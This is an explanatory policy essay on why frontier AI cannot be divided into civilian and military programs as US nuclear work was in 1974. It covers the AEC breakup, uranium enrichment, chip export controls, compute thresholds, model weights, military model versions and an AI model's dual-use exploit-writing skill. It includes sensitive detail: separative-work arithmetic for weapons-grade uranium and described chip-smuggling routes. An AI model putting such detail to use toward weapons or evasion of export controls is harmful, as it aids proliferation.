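# Why frontier AI cannot be divided into civilian and weapons programs as nuclear work was

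## What the 1974 law separated and what it kept together

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency in charge of nuclear energy in the United States from 1947 to January 1975. It built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and, from 1954, licensed the companies that wanted to generate it. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC and split its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the rest. ERDA became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

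People who design oversight for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, often look to the 1974 division of nuclear work. One AI model can help both an accountant and a military planner, and nuclear energy looks like an earlier technology that the United States sorted into a civilian part and a weapons part. But anyone who wants to divide responsibility for AI on the nuclear pattern has to distinguish two splits, only one of which Congress made in 1974. Congress made the regulator–developer split, which puts those who license and inspect a technology in a different body from those who build or promote it. It did not make the civilian–weapons split, which puts civilian and weapons work in different programs, with different facilities, staff or materials. Once the Act took effect, the people who ran the bomb program and the people who ran research on solar heating worked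 for the same administrator.

### One agency with three jobs

In 1946 Congress first decided who should control atomic energy, after a fight that Mazuzan and Walker (1984) recount in *Controlling the Atom*, a history written for the NRC. The War Department's planning, which began in 1944, led to the May-Johnson bill of autumn 1945, which implied military control. Atomic scientists protested. The Senate set up a special committee, led by Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, which produced a rival draft. President Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

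Supporters of civilian control won, but with concessions to the military. Five commissioners appointed by the president would run the new agency, but one of its four operating divisions would handle military applications, and a Military Liaison Committee could reach the president through the civilian secretaries of the armed forces. Civilians directed the agency, but its work was mostly on weapons. As Mazuzan and Walker describe the 1946 law, the AEC's principal functions were to produce fissionable material for weapons and to make the weapons that the military required. The law also encouraged peaceful uses, but these came second, and the AEC put off major civilian projects until the weapons program was firmly established.

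Congress rewrote the law in 1954 so that private companies could own and run reactors under AEC licenses. The agency now had to encourage companies to build reactors and also protect the public from those reactors, and these duties conflicted. The same commissioners also oversaw weapons work, which gave them three major functions.

The AEC tried to deal with the tension internally. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the development programs, to a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 it moved that staff to separate offices away from headquarters. These steps partly separated the people who reviewed reactors from the people who promoted them, but the same five commissioners were still responsible for both.

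Complaints about that arrangement grew with the nuclear industry. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in its report on the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, said the act separated regulation from development in response to growing criticism that the AEC had a basic conflict between the two. Over seven days of hearings between December 1973 and March 1974, the committee heard from AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Friends of the Earth.

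The conflict of interest was only one reason for breaking up the AEC, and probably not the main one. President Nixon's first proposal to reorganize the government's energy work, in 1971, would have moved policy and funding for the AEC's research into a new Department of Natural Resources and otherwise left the AEC intact, as both regulator and developer. He did not propose breaking it up until June 1973. The Senate committee attributed the change to the rising importance of energy research and a wish to make the best use of the AEC's existing facilities. In November, a month after the Arab oil embargo began, Nixon asked Congress to consider the new research agency and the new nuclear commission separately from his wider plans, so that they would pass sooner. The committee gave ERDA the primary mission of developing technologies that could make the country self-sufficient in energy as early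 as 1984.

The 1974 Act's drafters wanted an energy agency, and the AEC had the laboratories it would need. Many of those laboratories also designed or made weapons, so the weapons work moved to the new agency with them. This suggests that the Act was not a considered answer to the problem of a technology with both civilian and military uses.

### How the Act divided the AEC

In section 2 of the Act, Congress declared it in the public interest to separate the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions" from its other functions. The same section listed the AEC's military and production activities, alongside basic research, among the work Congress wanted ERDA to continue. Accordingly, section 201(f) gives the NRC all the licensing and related regulatory functions. Section 104(c) gives ERDA all functions of the AEC except where the Act provides otherwise, and section 104(d) transfers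 specific divisions to ERDA, including Military Application, which ran the weapons program, and Naval Reactors, which designed power plants for the Navy's ships.

| What the AEC did | Successor in January 1975 | Section of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and regulation of private reactors and nuclear materials | NRC | 201(f) |
| Design and production of nuclear weapons | ERDA | 104(c) and (d) |
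| Naval propulsion reactors | ERDA | 104(c) and (d) |
| Production of plutonium, tritium and enriched uranium | ERDA | 104(c) |
| Civilian reactor development, fusion and basic research | ERDA | 104(c) |
| Control of secret nuclear information | ERDA | 104(c) |

Congress removed one function from the AEC and transferred the rest together, without separating the civilian programs from the military ones.

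The 1974 law kept the compromise of 1946 inside ERDA. The administrator had to come from civilian life and could not have been on active duty as a regular officer in the previous two years, but the director of military application had to be a serving officer of general or flag rank. Military personnel could work at ERDA on loan, but their own service could not direct their work there. The Act provided for six assistant administrators. One was responsible for national security, and the other five were responsible for fossil energy; nuclear energy; environment and safety; conservation; and solar, geothermal and advanced systems.

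The law split the AEC's staff unevenly. About 6,320 employees went to ERDA and 1,970 to the NRC, so the regulator received a little under a quarter of them. *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck, 1982) gives ERDA a total of 7,222 transferred employees, but that figure includes people from other agencies, among them the Department of the Interior. The two counts are consistent if roughly 900 came from outside the AEC. Neither count includes the contractors who did most of the AEC's practical work. According to Buck, ERDA's field facilities comprised some 55 plants and laboratories with about 91,000 contractor staff.

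The law's split between regulator and developer also had a large gap. The NRC now regulated the private nuclear industry, but it gained authority over ERDA's own facilities only in the cases that Congress listed in section 202: demonstration breeder reactors, other new demonstration reactors that either fed a utility's grid or served to prove a design for commercial use, and certain stores for high-level radioactive waste. The list leaves out the factories that made weapons and the reactors that made plutonium for those weapons. Congress also specified that nothing in the sections setting up the NRC's main offices limited ERDA's functions relating to the safety of its activities and the safeguarding of its materials. ERDA therefore ran the weapons plants and was also responsible for their safety, much as the AEC had been.

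The 1974 Act put an outside regulator over companies but not over the government's own weapons makers. A planner who copies this arrangement for AI will also copy that gap unless they deliberately close it.

### The review of the weapons programs

Congress was not sure that an energy agency should keep responsibility for nuclear weapons. In section 307(b) of the Act, it directed ERDA's administrator to study with the Secretary of Defense, during the agency's first year, whether to move the military functions to the Defense Department or another agency. Buck connects this order with a long-running worry in Congress about civilian control of military nuclear work. The review also covered Restricted Data, the legal category for secret nuclear information.

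The administrator was Robert Seamans, an engineer and former Secretary of the Air Force. His agency finished the study, *Funding and Management Alternatives for ERDA Military Application and Restricted Data Functions*, in January 1976. It weighed nine alternatives, which ranged from ERDA keeping everything, perhaps with better cost reporting, to a third federal agency taking over the weapons program or its funding. In the intermediate options, the Defense Department would fund some of the work, or both fund and manage it.

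In an appendix on programs that served defense without making weapons themselves, ERDA (1976) reported that no facility in its fuel-cycle and production complex operated exclusively for military purposes. Uranium enrichment is the clearest example. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. The government built its three plants, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth, for the weapons program. It stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, and by 1976 the plants worked almost entirely for civilian power.

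The three enrichment plants also worked as a single system. Paducah supplied slightly enriched uranium to Oak Ridge and Portsmouth, which enriched it further. Both produced fuel for power reactors, usually at 2 to 4 percent uranium-235. Only Portsmouth produced highly enriched uranium, at up to 97 percent, for Navy ships and research reactors. This took less than 5 percent of the plant's effort, and ERDA's staff judged that running part of Portsmouth as a separate plant for the Navy would make no economic sense.

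The reactors that made plutonium and tritium did more military work, but they too served civilian needs. The one production reactor still running at Richland, Washington, could make weapons-grade plutonium and was making other plutonium for nonmilitary needs. ERDA also sold the reactor's steam to a public power company to generate electricity. Savannah River, in South Carolina, worked mainly for the weapons program. It also made plutonium-238 for spacecraft and cardiac pacemakers and californium-252 for cancer treatment research, and it processed spent fuel from nonmilitary reactors.

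Naval Reactors was even harder to divide. It was a joint program of ERDA and the Navy, and the same person had headed both halves since it began. It had built the power plants for 106 submarines and seven surface ships then in operation, as well as the country's first large nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The pressurized-water design it developed for submarines became the most common type in the civilian industry.

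ERDA's staff acknowledged that a transfer would put defense work under the Defense Department, give each agency a more focused mission, and show the public more clearly what nuclear weapons cost. They thought better accounting could address most of the concern about cost without a transfer, particularly if the Defense Department paid ERDA for new weapons material. They also warned that breaking up shared plants would lead to poor use of the plants and harm civilian programs in the near term, and would later create steady pressure to duplicate staff and equipment. They wrote that transferring the program that made nuclear power sources for spacecraft, "although not impossible, would be wholly impracticable."

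One should read this with some care. The people who wrote the appendix worked for the official in charge of the very programs it discusses, and they had every reason to find those programs indivisible. Still, the layout of the enrichment plants did not depend on who described it. The Secretary of Defense, whose department stood to gain the weapons program, also joined in recommending that it stay where it was. (His department would have gained the bills as well, which may have cooled its interest.)

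According to Buck, Seamans concluded that dividing management and funding between agencies would harm the weapons program. He recommended separate budgets for weapons and energy, with the assistant administrator for national security responsible for ensuring that weapons work had priority in the laboratories and plants. Another consideration was that the weapons laboratories could do energy research that few others could. ERDA devoted part of a further set of appendices to the weapons complex's secondary work on energy, safeguards and the environment. For instance, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California designed nuclear weapons and also supplied research for an experimental geothermal plant.

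President Ford accepted the advice in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Defense-Related Programs* (1976). He agreed that ERDA should go on funding and managing the programs, that the Defense Department should show Congress separately what each new nuclear weapon cost ERDA, and that a further review after two or three years would be desirable. The result was thus mainly a change in bookkeeping. In waste management, by contrast, Seamans had put ERDA's operations for civilian and defense waste into a single division.

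*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the AEC's breakup, recounts that ERDA and two other agencies merged into the new Department of Energy on October 1, 1977. The weapons program moved with ERDA and is still in the department. This time, only one congressman asked whether it belonged in a civilian energy agency. Boyle, the department's chief historian, said that in recent years over two-thirds of the department's budget has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, including maintaining the stockpile, research and cleaning up old sites (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

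### What kept power plants apart from bombs

In practice, civilian work such as running an electric utility was still separate from weapons work such as running a bomb factory, and most people who appeal to the nuclear precedent probably have this split in mind. It was older than the 1974 Act and was never complete. It rested on ownership, secrecy and control of material, and did not depend on having one agency for each side.

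Ownership already divided civilian from weapons work before 1974. The 1946 law gave the government both the fissile material (chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it, and the monopoly on the material lasted until 1964. After 1954 a company with a license could own a power reactor, but no company could own a bomb factory. Private firms still worked on the weapons side as contractors in government-owned plants. Du Pont operated Savannah River, and Goodyear's atomic subsidiary ran Portsmouth. Ownership was therefore a useful but incomplete guide to whether a plant was civilian or part of the weapons program.

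The secrecy rules divided nuclear technology differently. The category of Restricted Data dates from the 1946 Act and, as ERDA summarized it, covers information on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the responsible agency releases it. The third subject includes civilian power. The government opened up a civilian field by deciding, subject by subject, what to declassify. In 1976, work on laser fusion and isotope separation still produced Restricted Data, although both had civilian uses.

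The material also helped separate civilian from weapons work. Power reactors ran on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so an inspector could tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it. But the Senate committee pointed out that all commercial reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, which can be used in bombs once a plant has separated it from the spent fuel. By the committee's figures, license holders already had authorization for about a million pounds of plutonium and enriched uranium, roughly half of it weapons-grade. This is why the duties of the NRC, a civilian regulator, included the security of bomb material from the beginning.

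The 1974 Act is a precedent for giving the testing or licensing of AI to one body and keeping its building and promotion in others, though the Act left a gap around government plants. It offers no precedent for giving commercial AI to a civilian agency and military AI to a defense agency. Congress considered a similar split for nuclear weapons, asked for a study, and left the arrangement unchanged. Dividing AI this way would require some counterpart to the title deeds, secrecy rules and measurable material that maintained the line between civilian and military nuclear work.

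### Four terms from AI

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

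*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or change its behavior. It usually takes a small fraction of the original training compute, and it produces a new set of weights and leaves the original file unchanged.

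## Can a scarce material mark the line? Uranium, chips and model weights

Fissile material has the most obvious counterparts in AI of all the things that separated nuclear power plants from bomb factories. It is scarce and hard to make, inspectors can measure it, and its composition suggests its intended use. If AI had something similar, a government could use it to draw a legal line between civilian and weapons work and assign each side to a different agency. The candidates are the advanced chips that train and run models, the amount of training compute, and the model weights.

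### Why uranium made a usable boundary

Enrichment is hard because uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to uranium-238, which makes up 99.3 percent of natural uranium, so a plant has to separate the two by a very small difference in mass. Modern plants pass uranium gas through chains of hundreds or thousands of centrifuges. Each spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more and raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons.

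| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Usual purpose | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.711% | Feed for enrichment plants | 10 tonnes |
| Reactor-grade uranium | 3.5–5% | Power stations | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Weapons-grade uranium | 90% or more | Bombs, some naval reactors | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium | none | Bombs, some reactor fuel | 8 kg |

If an inspector at a fuel factory finds uranium enriched to 4 percent, it is what a power station needs. Uranium enriched to 90 percent would give the inspector reason to ask what it is for, but would not prove it is for weapons, because some naval and research reactors also run on highly enriched uranium. The formal border between low and high enrichment is 20 percent. Around that level a bomb becomes possible in theory but hardly practical, because it would need so much uranium.

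The last column of the table comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, after allowing for processing losses. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb. Inspectors use it to schedule visits often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between them. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms where the IAEA uses 8, and Moore estimates that the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument for lowering the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about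 eight. The agency is short of money, so the numbers probably reflect its budget as well as physics.

### How close reactor fuel is to bomb fuel

Four percent looks a long way from ninety. In terms of the work that goes into enrichment, though, reactor fuel is most of the way to bomb fuel. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class handout, gives the standard formula. An enrichment plant splits a mass *F* of feed into a mass *P* of product and a mass *W* of depleted leftovers, called tails. If *f*, *p* and *w* are the shares of uranium-235 in the three, the separative work *S* is

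S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

No uranium disappears in the process, so F = P·(p − w) / (f − w) and W = F − P. Separative work is measured in kilograms, usually called separative work units. It is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal plant, and therefore to the energy and capital required.

Suppose a plant starts from natural uranium at 0.711 percent and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. To make one kilogram at 4 percent, it needs 9.0 kilograms of feed and discards 8.0. The formula gives 2.92 + 46.18 − 43.83, or about 5.3 units of work. To make one kilogram at 90 percent, the plant needs 218 kilograms of feed and 193 units of work. When that uranium reaches 4 percent, the plant has 24.2 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel and has done about 128 of the 193 units. Only 65 units remain, so about two-thirds of the work of making bomb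 uranium is done while the material is still in the civilian range.

This is because most of the work is removing uranium-238, and most of it is removed early. The first stage discards 194 of the 218 kilograms, and the second discards 23.

Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent for fuel takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent, the level weapon designers are said to prefer, and that enriching it to 60 percent takes 97 percent of that work. Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent before the American strikes of June 2025, according to a leaked IAEA report. By Holdren's arithmetic, that stock had taken some 55,000 separative work units to make, and a further 1,500 would in theory turn it into 283 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 11 to 14 bombs. The same centrifuges can also serve either purpose. About 2,900 modern ones can supply one large power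 station or enrich the uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design.

So the boundary depended on states declaring their material and inspectors checking the declarations, as well as on physics. The IAEA defines diversion as taking nuclear material out of peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", which puts the burden of explanation on the state. Inspectors concentrated on declared sites until around 1990, when some states under full safeguards were found to have undeclared material in undeclared places. In 1993 the agency began a program to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The program led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for wider inspection.

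The limit that inspectors enforce also doesn't quite match the line between civilian and military use, because the rules prohibit bombs but can allow other military uses. Under the standard agreement, a state may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a naval reactor if it makes an arrangement with the agency and builds no explosives with the material.

### What AI has in place of uranium

The best-known comparison between enriching uranium and training AI models comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Miners dig uranium ore, and a plant enriches it to a low or high level. Similarly, factories make chips, and developers use them to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and governments can monitor both.

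Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison between chips and enriched uranium has limits. Enriched uranium has few likely uses, while a capable model has very many. Chips do the processing, so they correspond to centrifuges, and the data they process corresponds to uranium. Chips are also harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive, and inspectors cannot match emissions to a known chemistry. These concessions deserve particular weight because Sastry and colleagues favor governing AI through compute. Afina and Lewis (2023) make a stronger case against the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, arguing that tiny traces of bomb material can expose a secret program, whereas AI is essentially software with uses everywhere.

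| Candidate | Scarce? | Countable? | Hard to copy? | A clue to purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps track | Yes | No |
| Training compute | At the frontier | Yes, from the developer's records | Less so each year | No |
| Weights | Only until release | Not once copies spread | No | No |

### Advanced chips

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each item with both civilian and weapons uses on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. New entrants have to compete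 with decades of accumulated investment. Stockpiling is of limited use because each generation of chips overtakes the last within a few years. The relevant AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule about them need not affect laptops. Belfield thinks a registry of who owns them could start with reports from only six companies.

Chips are harder to control after they are sold than while they are being made. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant," but that judgment now looks wrong.

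One of many alleged smuggling cases involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Grunewald also cites a press report that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, some of which Megaspeed may have bought.

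Trade and purchasing records provide other evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also finds that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, as part of larger contracts. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

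These figures differ by a factor of several hundred because they measure different things. Kondi counted only chips that documents name, which must be a small fraction of the total. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, though a gap of $3.2 billion is hard to explain that way. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, but much of the remote use was legal. The exact size of the leak is uncertain, but it can no longer plausibly be called trivial.

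Chips can probably still be counted. They are solid objects, and Nvidia eventually accounted for most of Megaspeed's, if its statement is right. But states have to declare their uranium, and IAEA inspectors have a right to check it. Megaspeed's chips had no equivalent system. The seller checked them itself, after the sale, and had an interest in the result.

Remote access is a harder problem, because no chip has to cross a border. A company in Shanghai could rent a data center in Malaysia and train a model there. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than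 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and 12 million units is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Networked data centers count as one. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

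This is a serious control, but it draws a line by nationality. The remote-access test depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, so it treats a Chinese online retailer and a Chinese missile designer the same way. Morrison Foerster describes the wider aim of the chip controls as limiting China's ability to build frontier models "for military and civilian purposes." The universities that Kondi identified illustrate the same problem among buyers, because a chip in a laboratory with defense ties is identical to one in a hospital.

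### Training compute

Regulators count the operations used to train a model because a developer can estimate that number in advance. As Belfield explains, regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it.

Two laws impose duties on AI developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers who train a model above it must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue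 above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risk.

The federal government also used 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order that required companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and the Californian line. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, putting it over the European line but under the Californian one.

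Compute thresholds don't depend on what a model is for. The EU AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national-security purposes, but that exemption is in a separate clause and applies regardless of compute. Compute measures a model's scale, so regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely, but governments can't use it to decide which ones belong with the defense ministry.

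A compute threshold can even miss a military system while catching civilian ones. Sastry and colleagues caution that small, specialized models could pose major risks with little compute, and they give military applications as the example. A program that picks out tanks in drone footage might fall far below a threshold that every leading chatbot exceeds. More enrichment left uranium with fewer civilian uses, whereas more training compute tends to make a model useful for more things, both civilian and military.

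Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve, while uranium enrichment levels do not. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a threshold that could trigger a worldwide pause in training, but call compute an indirect proxy that better methods would soon outdate. Suppose such methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could then be matched using 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and 10²⁴ in under seven. The European Commission can revise the EU's threshold without going back to the full parliament, which helps, but a lower threshold also catches many more harmless models.

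Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, speeds this up. The developer gets part of the benefit of the expensive training run without paying for it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with several much smaller models trained on R1's answers. Counting the operations used to train such a small model leaves out most of the computation it depends on.

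Sastry and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread to developers with less compute, and suggest that controls may affect when this happens more than whether it does. Belfield's case assumes that progress will keep coming from ever larger training runs in huge, visible data centers. Belfield names better algorithms and training spread across distant sites among the developments that would weaken it. A compute threshold is still a reasonable trigger for testing, provided that a regulator, whether civilian or military, keeps revising it.

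### Weights

At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, a careful inventory will reveal the theft because the owner has a kilogram less. Nuclear accountants rely on this method, but it doesn't work for model weights because copying them leaves the original in place.

Nuclear weapon designs can be copied too. But as Sastry and colleagues observe, a design has often not been enough to build a bomb without the material, so a leaked design does not defeat the whole system of controls. They find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a person with moderate expertise who obtains the weights can skip the stage that chip controls and compute thresholds are meant to govern. Although weights can be copied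 like a document, they resemble enriched uranium more than a weapon design, in that the expensive work has already been done.

Many developers publish their weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has done so with models in its Kimi series. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes, the company rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. If the filings are right, export controls failed to keep the chips out. Either way, chip controls do not restrict the downloaded copies of Kimi.

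The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the United States' list of export-controlled goods. The new category, 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It excluded published weights, since a license requirement cannot retrieve a file that anyone may download. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The chip rule of November 2026 formally removed the category, as Morrison Foerster notes, although in June 2026 the government had applied export controls to access to two Anthropic models.

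The remaining safeguard is the security of the developer's own computers. Belfield reported that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. A company at that level can probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes the fourth or fifth level. A government can require stronger security for weights and test a model before release, but the same security would have to protect both commercial and military models.

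## Can a weapons model be separated from a civilian one?

If no material can separate civilian AI from weapons AI, a government could try to separate the models themselves, keeping one for the armed forces and another for everyone else. American defense and intelligence agencies already use separately named versions, such as Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Whether these are different models depends on the stage at which the developer starts to treat the government customer differently.

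### From one training run to two versions

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, the model learns to predict text and images from a huge collection of data, much of it from the internet. It picks up general abilities such as programming, translation and recognizing objects. Fine-tuning then makes the model more useful for particular work and shapes what it will refuse to do. After that, the developer writes instructions that the model receives before every request, connects it to tools such as a search engine or a database, adds filters, decides who may use it, and chooses the computers it runs on. A developer can pretrain a model once and vary all the later steps for each customer.

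In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) gives the example of a model that learned to recognize objects in pretraining and could, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, detect the movements of an adversary's missiles.

In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for American national-security agencies. These models refuse less often when given classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and are stronger in the languages those agencies need. Fine-tuning could produce all of these differences in ability. Anthropic put the models through the same safety tests as its others and limits their use to people in classified environments. It also reported that the defense contractor Palantir had built Claude into its work on classified networks.

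OpenAI's military versions differ from its commercial ones mainly in where they run and on what terms. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom ChatGPT for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff AI tools. This version runs on government-approved cloud computers, and OpenAI does not train its commercial models on the Pentagon's data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms for classified networks. The company runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, keeps engineers with security clearances involved, and does not install the model on devices in the field. The Pentagon may use it for all lawful purposes, within limits on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

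Google's military and commercial versions seem even closer. In April 2026, GenAI.mil's users received Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's newest commercial model at the time, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The site had 1.7 million users by the end of August, Fortune (2026) reported.

| Step | What changes for the government | Example |
|---|---|---|
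| Pretraining | Nothing announced | None |
| Fine-tuning | Fewer refusals, more defense knowledge | Claude Gov |
| Filters | The developer may keep or loosen them | OpenAI keeps its own on classified networks |
| Tools | Links to military software and data | Claude in Palantir's systems |
| Access | Authorized staff only | Claude Gov, GenAI.mil |
| Hosting | Government cloud or classified network | ChatGPT, Claude |

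The most contested difference is how often a military model should refuse requests. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates," according to documents in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the contract language is in dispute, and OpenAI said in February that it would not supply models with their guardrails off. Developers mostly set refusals after pretraining, so a model that refuses to plan an air strike may still be able to plan one.

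One institution can also use the same model for both kinds of work. Anthropic expected Claude to help the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory with nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon, after a dispute with Anthropic, planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October 2026. This plan suggests the Pentagon was buying a general product that competitors also sell.

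### Finding a flaw to repair it or to exploit it

Computer security is the clearest example of one skill with two uses. Suppose a program sets aside room for a hundred characters but never checks whether a message is longer. A defender reads the code, notices the missing check, sends an overlong message to confirm that the program crashes, and adds the check. An attacker can find and confirm the flaw in the same way, then work out a message that takes control of the program. Defenders also do this last step, called exploit development, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing.

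In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at cybersecurity. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they did not explicitly train it for security. General gains in coding, reasoning and working independently made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. In a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic probably could not have sold the defensive skill alone without making the model a worse programmer.

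Anthropic instead restricted who could use the model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it planned for eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that the speed of checking and patching them now limited progress. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in early June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

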